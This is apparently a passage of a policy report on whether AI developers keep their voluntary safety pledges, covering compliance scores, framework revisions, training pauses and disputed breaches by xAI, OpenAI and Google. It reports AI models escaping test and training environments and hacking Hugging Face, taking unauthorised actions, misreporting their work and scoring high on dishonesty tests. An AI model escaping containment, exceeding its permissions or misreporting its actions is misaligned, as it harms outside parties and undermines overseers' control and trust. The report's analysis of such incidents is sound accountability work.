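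The size and source of the defector's gain look more informative. The American government gained little by leaving the Paris Agreement that it could not have gained by staying and missing its target. Seagram gained access to a form of advertising that its competitors had given up. Hemphill cites evidence that alcohol advertising mostly moves drinkers from one brand to another. If so, a distiller that stayed off the air could expect to lose customers to one that did not, which is very close to the commercial problem in the five-company example. In the banking case, much of the gain from leaving came from politicians who wanted the alliance to fail. A careful bank would have faced the same threat from Texas even if every other member had stayed, so the episode is weaker evidence of how rivals' conduct undermines a promise.

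Who had the power to end each agreement also mattered. Eight people on a trade association's board could abolish the advertising ban in one meeting. The United Nations convened the banks' alliance, which gave it prestige but did not stop its members from voting to close it. Under the Paris Agreement, the remaining governments must keep producing targets and reports whether or not the United States takes part. Their targets need not be ambitious, but a government must decide openly to leave, and no small group of disappointed members can dissolve the treaty. The Seoul pledge has no comparable timetable, since it set a single deadline for publishing a framework.

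Three cases are far too few to determine which of these differences was decisive. Paris differs in several ways from the two agreements that collapsed, including that its members are governments rather than competing companies. The cases are also famous because something dramatic happened, so they are a poor guide to how often breaches spread. If the banking alliance had survived, hardly anyone would remember that GLS had left it. Agreements that hold for decades, such as the safety programme of the American nuclear operators' institute INPO, attract less attention than those that fall apart. To estimate how often one breach leads to another, researchers would have to choose agreements without regard to how they ended and record every known breach, including those that nobody imitated.

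Even a few cases can refute a sweeping claim, though. The Paris Agreement lost a leading member without many others following. The distillers abandoned their ban on television advertising once members thought they would be better off without it, even though they had kept it for 48 years.

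## How far AI developers have kept their promises

The available measurements suggest that AI developers have kept roughly half of their promises, but almost all the evidence comes from what the companies publish about themselves. These measurements are also a poor guide to whether a company will keep a promise when doing so is expensive. A few cases from 2025 and 2026 are more informative on that point.

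### The White House commitments

Wang and colleagues turned the eight White House commitments into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the pledge. They gave each of the 16 signatories one point or none per indicator. Publishing reports on new models counts for more in the total than rewarding outsiders who find flaws, because the first commitment produced seven indicators and the second only two. The researchers used only what the companies had published by the end of 2024, and ignored press reports and leaks. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 363, about three-quarters. The whole team discussed the rest. Much of the disagreement came from the vague wording of the commitments.

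The average score was 53%, or 16 of the 30 points. OpenAI scored highest with 25 points (83%) and Apple lowest with four (13%), although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45%.

Of the first seven signatories, Inflection scored only 37%, while the other six averaged 74%. Those six were also the only signatories that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models. The forum publishes technical guidance meant partly to help companies keep commitments like these. Forum membership, rather than signing early, may therefore explain the six companies' higher scores, but there are too few companies to separate the two effects.

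Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, with an average score of 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three indicators, and only Anthropic mentioned a programme for detecting threats from its own staff.

However, a zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. A company that guards its weights well but doesn't disclose its measures gets the same score as one that does nothing. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and describing security measures in detail could help a thief. Some signatories also develop few models of their own, so they have few weights to protect. The 17% is therefore a poor estimate of how secure the weights are. Wang and colleagues point out that at least one company had disclosed enough to meet each security indicator,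 so the others could probably reveal more without harming themselves.

Other features of the method inflate the scores. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated sound and images, largely because those that made no such models got the points automatically. The eight companies that did make them averaged 84%. All 16 got a point for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, whether or not they shared anything there. Meta got a point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

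The true compliance rate could thus be higher or lower than 53%. The differences between indicators are probably more reliable, at least where companies had no reason to hide what they did. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps sell the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements to share non-public information with the government. Members of Responsible Care similarly reduced accidents but not pollution.

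### Which Seoul signatories have published a framework

The Seoul promise to publish a framework is easier to check. In December 2025, ten months after the deadline, eight signatories were still missing from METR's count. Six had published no framework, according to METR's online list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The other two had published less than the pledge required. IBM had summarised its existing rules for governing AI, and Samsung had a framework only for AI that runs on its devices.

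The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no framework in mid-2026, and it urges Mistral to publish a full one. The latest count of the other companies without a framework is METR's December list.

The twelve companies that complied include all the leading American developers, so the frameworks cover more of the industry's most advanced work than the 60% compliance rate suggests. But the rate overstates the pledge's effect, because Anthropic and OpenAI already had frameworks before the summit. Publishing a framework is also easier than following it, and does not show whether the signatories would keep their promise to stop work on a model that they could not make safe.

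### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for action on catastrophic risks from AI, covers a much wider range of conduct in its index. For the July 2026 edition, its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, including public documents, news reports, tests of the companies' models and replies to a survey. The evidence covered 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, safety frameworks, and whistleblowing and governance. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, and could weight the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged their grades within each area, then averaged the six area grades to get each company's overall grade.

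| Company | Overall grade, winter 2025 | Overall grade, July 2026 | Safety framework grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B− |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | C− |
| Z.ai | D | D− | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | D− |
| xAI | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F |

These grades reflect how responsible the reviewers think a company is, which is different from whether it has kept its promises. Only one of the 37 indicators concerns the Seoul pledge. Alibaba and DeepSeek never signed it, but a lack of published safety rules still counts against them. Another indicator records whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. A company could refuse to endorse that statement without breaking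 any promise.

The institute also gives companies credit for answering its survey, and the five that answered hold the top five places. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, or the answers may have given reviewers evidence they lacked for the other four. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies report and has to assume it is true.

The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous thresholds. Some of these companies now make a pause depend on what competitors do. The reviewers concluded that the changes had undermined safety frameworks across the industry, even if they were open revisions rather than breaches, and want Anthropic and Google DeepMind to reverse theirs.

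Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its reviewers are prominent researchers and advocates with similar concerns. Mistral objected that the index penalises companies that release their model weights and let customers add their own safety controls. The reviewers' views matter much more for the letter grades than for the finding about pause pledges. Someone less worried about catastrophe might grade the same evidence quite differently, but anyone can check the finding about pause pledges by comparing the old frameworks with the new ones.

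SaferAI, a nonprofit specialising in risk management, publishes its own ratings of safety frameworks and updated them in July 2026. But the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence, so agreement between their ratings would not be fully independent confirmation.

### Anthropic's stronger safeguards in May 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections than it had used for any earlier model. Its framework required these protections for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 could do this, but said it could no longer rule it out. It therefore made the model's weights harder to steal and added filters to block dangerous requests.

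The promise probably made some difference here. Anthropic had written the rule before the model existed, and no public accident had forced the company to act. It would have had good reasons to take precautions anyway, since a terrorist attack planned with its chatbot would be a disaster for the company too. But without a written threshold, it could more easily have waited until it was sure the model was dangerous. The promise was also easier to keep because Anthropic could still release the model.

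OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in June 2025 the company described similar preparations as its models approached the High threshold for biology. Two close rivals therefore tightened their safeguards at about the same time. This doesn't show that either copied the other, since their models may have reached similar abilities together.

### OpenAI's training pause in August 2026

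OpenAI gave up more by holding back in August 2026. In July, during an internal test, its models had broken out of their test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI immediately paused the use of its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or reach the internet. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model not involved in the hack, had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It paused all work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

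Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) and *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) both link the restrictions on Astra to OpenAI's framework. The link is convincing for Astra, especially because OpenAI acted more than three weeks before it confirmed the rating. Some Astra training continued under the new rules, which seems compatible with the framework, which requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards.

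The framework explains the other measures less well. OpenAI restricted its research clusters before it had reached any conclusion about Astra, so the hack must have been the reason. The two-week pause was not limited to Astra, and OpenAI said it now needed an approach that went beyond the existing framework. It told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but in its own announcement it named the hack as one of two developments that had made the work more urgent.

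OpenAI also had selfish reasons to slow down. Several senior safety staff had recently left, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Andrew Freedman of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom argued more researchers would have left without a pause. The company was also preparing to go public, and a second hack could have frightened investors.

Other commercial pressures worked in the opposite direction. The Chinese journalist 刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, cites reports that OpenAI's revenue had grown by 18% to $6.7 billion in the second quarter, which disappointed investors because Anthropic was growing much faster. Some commentators suspected that the pause was a marketing exercise, or wondered whether laboratories would start blaming safety for training runs that had gone badly. Outsiders have little means of telling whether a laboratory paused for safety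 or for one of these other reasons.

OpenAI reported that the pause caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and its new monitoring uses a lot of computing power. Experts told Forlini that the computing used to investigate the hack had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, which is very little relative to the company's revenue, though the lost research time may have been worth far more. The pause caused little delay for customers. Chief executive Sam Altman said it would delay later models but not the next one, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first warning.

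### A pause without a promise

Anthropic removed its commitment to pause in February 2026. In mid-August it was still arguing that it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed its own safeguards. But around the start of September it disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Two incidents prompted the pause, including one in which its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a British government security test.

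A serious enough incident can therefore make a company pause even after it has dropped its promise to do so. This weakens the case that OpenAI's framework caused its training pause, since OpenAI had suffered a worse incident and might well have paused without the framework. The framework may still have influenced which work OpenAI paused and what it required before restarting.

More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed a letter asking the American government to help build a mechanism for slowing AI development if necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Nolan describes the two companies as competing to look more attentive to safety while trying not to slow down so much that they lose customers to a more capable rival. According to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026), Altman said that the whole field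 would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI would act alone in the meantime.

The pauses were nearly the opposite of unravelling, at least for a few weeks. But the companies were reacting to a frightening summer, and such reactions may not last. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who had criticised its handling of GPT-5.3-Codex, welcomed the pauses but told Nolan that the industry needed predictable and verifiable limits on its pace instead of ad hoc decisions. A promise is most useful when nothing alarming has happened recently and a company has to slow down because of a test result.

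### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra comes closer to that situation, because it followed from internal tests. The company had planned to launch the model in October 2026. Astra was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reported that it was less honest with users than the previous model about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more prone to going ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools that might be unsafe. OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

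It is unclear whether any published promise required this. The thresholds in OpenAI's framework cover what a model can do, whereas GPT-6.1 Astra failed because of how it tended to behave. The framework does list safeguards against misalignment, but OpenAI's public explanation cited poor results and unreliability rather than a breached threshold.

Self-interest could easily have led to the same decision. Businesses will not want an AI agent that misreports what it has done or exceeds its instructions, so the model's safety problems were also product defects. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier and expected its future models to be even more capable, so it could skip one with little loss. The timing also made caution more attractive. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that another OpenAI model had escaped from a restricted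 training environment on 20 September, which led to a further pause in training.

With this decision, OpenAI still gave up a model that it had already trained and could have sold. The decision shows that competition does not always force a leading developer to release whatever it has, even when a rival is growing faster. But it is weak evidence that promises work, because OpenAI might have done the same without a framework. Anthropic's decision in May 2025 and OpenAI's restrictions on Astra are better evidence, because in both cases the companies acted on thresholds they had written down beforehand.

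### Low scores and following a defector

None of the scores can show that one company's breach led another to stop complying. Wang and colleagues measured each company only once, so they could not distinguish a company that had stopped complying from one that had never started. The Seoul signatories without frameworks had no published rules to loosen in response to a rival. At most, they may have dropped plans to write some after seeing that missing the deadline had no serious consequences, but a list of published documents could not show whether they had.

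The Future of Life Institute's grades come closer to showing change over time, because the institute grades companies about twice a year on mostly the same indicators. Four companies' grades fell between the last two editions, and only Meta's rose. But between those editions the institute added indicators on military work and serious safety incidents, and one new reviewer joined the panel. xAI, which had answered the earlier surveys, did not answer the latest one, so its fall from D to F may partly reflect missing information.

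Different measures can also give opposite results. The institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached. Four of the five also weakened their pledges to pause. Companies therefore appear to take their promises more seriously when judged by the number or length of their frameworks than when judged by their clauses on pausing.

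## Known breaches by AI developers and what followed for them

Average scores can hide the breaches that rivals are most likely to notice. Since early 2025, critics have accused xAI, OpenAI and Google of breaking specific promises when they released specific models. In some cases the promise was clear, while in others the company could plausibly say it had never made one.

### xAI's framework and its limit on dishonesty

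In February 2025, xAI published a draft framework that covered only future models "not currently in development". The company promised an updated version within three months (xAI, 2025) but missed the deadline, as the watchdog group The Midas Project noticed in May, according to 512 Pixels' *xAI Has Failed to Publish Final Version of Its Safety Policy*.

In July xAI released its flagship model, Grok 4, without a safety report. Fortune (2025) pointed out that xAI had committed in the Seoul pledge to be open about its models' abilities and risks. The company did not answer when Fortune asked whether a report existed. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, publicly called the release reckless.

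xAI published the full framework on 20 August (xAI, 2025). It allowed a model to be deployed only if its dishonesty rate was below 50% on a test called MASK, which compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie. Eight days later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model with a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. The *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (xAI, 2025) explains that this is the share of questions on which the model held a consistent belief and explicitly contradicted it, so evasive answers do not count as dishonest.

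xAI published the figure but did not mention that it exceeded the limit. It said that the result raised no serious concerns for now, because the model was meant for coding and few people would use it as a general assistant. It suggested that the high rate might partly stem from safety training that taught the model to answer every request without clear criminal intent. It also considered the model less dangerous overall than Grok 4, because it knew less about weapons and hacking. However, xAI acknowledged in the same document that customers could use the model as a general-purpose chatbot.

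xAI did not use a possible excuse in its framework, which allowed that, for some types of release, the expected benefits might outweigh the risks shown by a single test. Its example was a model with dangerous hacking abilities that xAI might release to trusted users to help them defend their systems. Grok Code Fast 1, however, was available to anyone, and TechDevNotes' *Grok Code Fast 1* lists GitHub Copilot, Cursor and five other coding tools that offered it free at launch.

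xAI's breach is the clearest of the group, because the company set a numerical limit on MASK scores and then published a result well above it. The watchdog AI Lab Watch argued in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* that MASK has almost nothing to do with the risk of a model causing a catastrophe by pursuing its own goals. The release is therefore stronger evidence of how seriously xAI took its rules than of how dangerous the model was.

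The next models came close to the limit. Grok 4 Fast, released in September, had a dishonesty rate of 47% when it reasoned before answering and 63% when it did not, according to Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*. The framework did not specify whether a model had to pass in both modes. Gallagher gives Grok 4.1 Thinking an "honesty rate" of 49%, but she places it just below the limit, so this must be the dishonesty rate.

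xAI (2025) kept the limit when it updated the framework in December. The June 2026 version by xAI (2026) no longer contains it. Removing the limit was a revision, and it means that a model with a score of 71.9% would no longer breach any specific number.

### What OpenAI's framework required for GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI argued in a note in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published with the model, that its framework required safeguards against misalignment only for a model that could also act on its own for long periods. The company said it had recently noticed that the framework was ambiguous and would clarify its intended meaning in future versions.

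OpenAI had taken many other precautions. It treated the model as High without definitive proof that it had reached that threshold. It trained the model to refuse harmful hacking requests, monitored conversations, and required users who often needed the riskier abilities to verify their identity. Outside testers spent more than 3,500 hours attacking one of these safeguards, and the American and British governments' AI testing institutes had early access to the model.

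The disputed safeguards concern OpenAI's own use of the model. OpenAI had been monitoring its staff's use of such models for about five months, but only after the fact, which it conceded could not prevent harm as an adequate safeguard would. So OpenAI had apparently not met the requirement, and its defence depended on the requirement not applying.

The framework also lists long-range autonomy separately, as an ability OpenAI was still studying. If a model has this ability and also reaches the High threshold in any area, the suggested response is a report on safeguards against misalignment. This supports OpenAI's claim that it saw the two abilities as a dangerous combination. But it also makes OpenAI's reading of the cybersecurity rule harder to accept, because under that reading the rule would add little to what the framework already suggested. This is not conclusive, since companies sometimes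 repeat themselves in policy documents.

Even on OpenAI's reading, the safeguards were necessary if the model had long-range autonomy. To judge whether it did, OpenAI relied on indirect tests and the opinions of its experts. Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* that a company that cannot rule out a dangerous ability should assume its model has it. OpenAI had followed this principle for hacking but not for autonomy. The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led the world on tests of autonomous work.

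OpenAI told Fortune it was confident that it had complied with the law, including SB 53, California's new AI safety law, which requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. A spokesperson said the model had completed the company's full testing and governance process and had not shown long-range autonomy. Nolan's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (2026) also quotes Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who objected that OpenAI had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release. OpenAI could have avoided most of the dispute by publishing its clarification a week earlier, as an open revision.

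The question came up again in July 2026, when OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face. According to Nolan's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), the models had reportedly worked independently for days, and The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, asked where the safeguards were now. OpenAI called the incident unprecedented and promised a review with outside advisers and a public technical report, but it did not say whether the models had reached its Critical threshold. The hack shows that the ability OpenAI was waiting for could arrive within months, but not that OpenAI broke its promise in February, because these were different and more capable models.

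### Google's missing and late safety reports

On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model reasons for longer. In its framework, Google promises new safety evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Some of this difference may come from the extra reasoning time rather than the update, but an increase this large seems material.

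The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson first replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When asked again, Google added that further safety evaluations had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety document. Gallagher, writing for The Midas Project, infers that Deep Think had been running on this new model all along.

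If she is right, Google's first answer was misleading. But that would not prove a breach, because the commitment she quotes is to carry out evaluations, and Google said it had done so. Outsiders could not see those evaluations when the updated mode came out. The evidence also comes mainly from the group making the accusation and depends on an inference about which model Google was running.

Google had faced a similar complaint a year earlier. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a short safety document about three weeks later. Google said the March version was experimental and that it would provide the document when the model became generally available. In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking the Seoul pledge. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including the British government's AI Security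 Institute, had examined the model. The complaint has some force because the public could already use the model in March.

### GPT-4.1 and the meaning of "frontier"

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, saying the model didn't need one because it was not a frontier model (one of the most advanced). *OpenAI updated its safety framework* by Goldman and Kahn (2025) quotes Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who complained that companies were using technical definitions of "frontier" to avoid publishing evaluations of powerful models.

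OpenAI's answer has merit because the White House promise to publish reports covered only the most powerful models. GPT-4.1 probably fell outside it, since OpenAI already sold models that were better at difficult reasoning. Bogen's complaint is better understood as a criticism of the promise, which lets a company release a widely used model without a report as long as a stronger one exists.

Most of these disputes involve terms such as "experimental", "frontier", "material" and "in conjunction with". The terms describe something real, but the company decides when they apply, usually on the day it wants to release a model. It may be acting in good faith, because rules written a year earlier can fit a new model badly. But a rival cannot easily tell whether the company believes its own interpretation or chose it for convenience.

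### How the breaches came to light

In most cases outsiders worked from documents that the companies had published themselves, or noticed that a promised document was missing.

| Disputed conduct | What gave it away | Who drew attention to it |
|---|---|---|
| xAI's late framework | The deadline in its own draft | The Midas Project |
| Grok 4 | No safety report | Journalists and staff at rival companies |
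| Grok Code Fast 1 | xAI's own test result and limit | AI Lab Watch |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI's note about its wording | The Midas Project, then a former OpenAI employee |
| Deep Think | A jump in test scores, then a new model a week later | The Midas Project |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Safety documents that came after the release | Journalists and British parliamentarians |
| GPT-4.1 | No safety report | Journalists and policy researchers |

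A handful of people do much of the monitoring of AI developers' safety commitments. The Midas Project keeps a public record of changes to safety policies and suspected violations of them. It also checked the Seoul signatories when their deadline expired, and reported in February 2025 that most of them, including Mistral AI, Meta and xAI, had not kept every part of their promise (The Midas Project, 2025). Zach Stein-Perlman runs AI Lab Watch alone. Steven Adler knew from his time at OpenAI how safety policies were meant to work.

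Press reports of alleged breaches can appear quickly. Nolan reported The Midas Project's allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex five days after the release. The Information reported on Grok Code Fast 1 about a month after its launch, in what it said was the first press coverage of the violation. In the five-company example, discovery within a month would be more than fast enough to deter a breach, but only if the other companies then responded.

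Staff at rival companies also watch one another's safety decisions. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on the same day as GPT-5.3-Codex, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown publicly criticised how Anthropic had decided that its model was safe. Calvin replied that the same criticism applied at least as strongly to OpenAI's judgment about autonomy. These exchanges were between individuals and did not commit their employers to anything.

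This method cannot reveal shortened tests or poorly guarded model weights. Even OpenAI did not discover the attack on Hugging Face first; KQED reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own. The known cases are therefore weighted towards promises about documents and towards companies that publish a lot. If xAI had not published its MASK score, outsiders would have had no breach to report. Mowshowitz makes a similar point about OpenAI, which was criticized partly because it had made a firm commitment and was open about not meeting it. A company can most easily avoid such criticism by promising or disclosing less.

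### What the companies lost

No fine, lawsuit or cancelled contract is publicly known to have followed from any of these releases, though some may have gone unreported. The California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating GPT-5.3-Codex, and companies rarely announce that a customer has turned them down over safety.

In most of these cases there was no law to enforce, because SB 53 only took effect in January 2026. Of the releases on the list, only GPT-5.3-Codex and Deep Think came later. Fines under SB 53 could reach millions of dollars, but Mowshowitz wrote that he would not delay GPT-5.3-Codex by even a day if the only reason were to avoid a fine.

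Grok Code Fast 1 kept its distributors. Microsoft offers it to customers and refers them to the model card that contains the failing score. Oracle also offers it, and Oracle's *xAI Grok Code Fast 1* recommends it for everyday coding work. Google Cloud's *xAI Grok models* lists several later Grok models for sale, even though Google competes directly with xAI. Distributors may have judged that a weak score on one honesty test mattered little for a coding tool, or may never have compared the score with xAI's promise.

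Anthropic also became an xAI customer. The software developer Simon Willison described a 2026 deal in which Anthropic would use all the capacity of xAI's Colossus data centre. Of xAI's rivals, Anthropic might have seemed the most likely to shun it for breaking its promises, but Anthropic evidently gave more weight to its need for computing power. Renting xAI's computers does not mean that Anthropic endorses its safety record.

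Several safety groups, including one that Adler co-founded, warned in a letter that xAI's safety record could affect how investors saw SpaceX, which had acquired xAI and was preparing to go public. WIRED reported that SpaceX's private valuation had risen above $1 trillion after the acquisition. Most of that value presumably has nothing to do with Grok, so the effect of a broken safety promise would be small compared with everything else investors were buying. For the same reason, the valuation cannot show that investors ignored the warning.

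The companies suffered some embarrassment. They had to answer hostile questions, and OpenAI had to defend its wording in public. Embarrassment may also have sped up the release of some documents, since xAI published its framework and first model card within weeks of the criticism of Grok 4. But xAI had been promising a framework since February, so the timing alone does not show that the criticism was the cause.

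OpenAI's largest known setback came later, with the Hugging Face hack and the training pauses that followed. Nobody has shown that the disputed safeguards would have prevented the hack, so it is unclear whether neglecting them led to this setback. The hack began during a cybersecurity test in a locked-down environment, and safeguards for ordinary internal use might not have stopped it.

SB 53 did not require disclosure of the hack, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI then asked California to extend the law to models still in development. Darren Kimura, head of the AI company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) for *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that such rules could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors less able to afford them, though he also thought the rules might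 be necessary. Any such advantage would come from the new law, so it would be a stretch to count it as a reward for a breach.

### Whether they gained

A company that went unpunished for breaking a commitment may not have benefited from the breach. To show that it did, a researcher would need to know how the company would have done if it had kept the commitment, and in particular how much later it would have released the model. None of the companies has published anything that would show this.

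For several of the releases, the developer could have gained little by delaying or omitting the safety document. If Google should have waited to release the updated Deep Think until its document was ready, it gained about a week by not waiting. Waiting for Gemini 2.5 Pro's first document would have taken about three weeks. A safety report for GPT-4.1 would have taken some of OpenAI's staff time, and perhaps delayed the release briefly if the evaluations were not finished. A week's lead can bring useful publicity when companies release competing models on the same day, but there is no evidence that customers chose any of these products because a report was missing.

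xAI may have saved more. To comply, it would have had to retrain Grok Code Fast 1 or hold it back. About three weeks after that launch it had another model that passed in one of its two modes, so a fix may not have taken very long, though the models were too different for a firm estimate. By missing its earlier deadline, xAI had also been able to release Grok 4 with no finished framework in force. That would have been a real advantage only if a finished framework would have delayed Grok 4, and xAI's eventual rules were not demanding.

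GPT-5.3-Codex is the most plausible case of a substantial gain, which would have come mainly from OpenAI's own use of the model rather than from customers. The disputed safeguards applied to large-scale use inside the company, where staff were using early versions of the model to find faults in its training and manage its launch. Chief executive Sam Altman said this had greatly sped up the work. If OpenAI had limited that use until it had better safeguards, it would presumably have released the model later, and perhaps its successors as well. The safeguards it introduced in August required what it called "substantial engineering work", which suggests that it might have saved significant effort by not adding them earlier. But those safeguards were for far more capable models, and OpenAI might have been able to protect GPT-5.3-Codex with much less work.

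The Codex app for Mac quickly reached a million downloads, and Gallagher puts OpenAI's valuation at $730 billion. This commercial success also does not show whether OpenAI benefited from not monitoring its own staff better. Users praised the model for its speed and for letting them redirect it in the middle of a task, and it would have had both qualities with better monitoring.

Rivals have much the same evidence. They can see that xAI kept its distributors and that OpenAI's coding tool sold well, but not how much either company saved. An executive who already wants to loosen a rule could easily take this as proof that breaking promises is profitable. A more careful one might notice that the best-documented breach, by xAI, looks more careless than calculated, since a company trying to profit from a broken promise would be unlikely to publish the number that revealed it.

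## Whether developers loosened their own rules because of rivals

Executives at rival companies could conclude from these cases that breaking a promise has few consequences. If any of them acted on that conclusion, changes to their companies' own rules should show it. OpenAI and Anthropic have set out in advance how a competitor's conduct could change their safeguards. Under these competitor clauses, one company's lapse could lead another to loosen its safeguards without breaking any promise.

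### OpenAI's competitor clause

A clause in the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets the company reduce its safeguard requirements in a risk area it tracks if another developer releases a model that reaches the High or Critical threshold in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists four conditions. The company must rigorously confirm that the risk has changed, publicly announce the adjustment, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

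The reasoning is that if a terrorist can get help elsewhere from a model without safeguards, OpenAI's refusal to help prevents less harm than it used to, but OpenAI still gives up as much by refusing.

Most of the known breaches would not meet the clause's terms. xAI broke its own limit on dishonesty, which OpenAI does not track, and a late safety report is not the same as a missing safeguard. But the clause responds to danger from competitors, whether or not they have broken a promise, so a company that never signed a pledge could trigger it by releasing a dangerous model.

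OpenAI is not publicly known to have used the clause, and formal use should be easy to spot because it requires an announcement. Rivals can also influence OpenAI's decisions less visibly. When its Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, OpenAI has it consider the "baseline risk from other deployments", including what is publicly known about other companies' safeguards. The four conditions do not apply to this judgment. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, but it may summarise or redact it, so a competitor's weak safeguards could change a decision without outsiders noticing.

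The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the requirements for High models very vague, because it is unclear how much assurance would be enough. A company with a vague standard can accept weaker safeguards without formally lowering it, so it has little need for a competitor clause.

### How a lapse could spread through such clauses

OpenAI's clause lets a company lower its safeguards to just above those of the least careful developer, however careful the rest of the industry is. Suppose safeguards are scored from 0 to 10, several companies are at 8, and one rival releases a dangerous model at 3. A company with the clause could drop to 4. If the rival then fell to 1, the company could drop to 2.

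The clause also limits the damage, because it requires a company to stay more careful than the least careful developer. Two companies with the same clause therefore can't take turns undercutting each other. Only a developer without the clause can start a decline in standards and keep it going.

The condition about overall risk constrains developers less than it appears to. Once one dangerous model is available without safeguards, a second probably adds less risk than the first did, and a third less again. Five companies could each conclude, perhaps correctly, that dropping their own safeguards would add little risk, and together remove most of the industry's safeguards. Restoring them would then be much harder, because one company acting alone would achieve little.

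The requirement for rigorous confirmation should stop OpenAI from acting on rumours. OpenAI can test how easily a rival's public model gives advice on weapons, but it can't inspect how well the rival guards its model weights. A rival's poor public safeguards would therefore lead OpenAI to loosen its own rules under the clause more readily than a rival's poor security would.

### The promise that Anthropic dropped

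Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), made a more demanding commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk "below acceptable levels". Anthropic grouped these measures into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). If it could not show that a model was well short of a danger threshold, it had to treat the model as having crossed it and move to the next level. Under this rule, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the stricter ASL-3 protections in May 2025.

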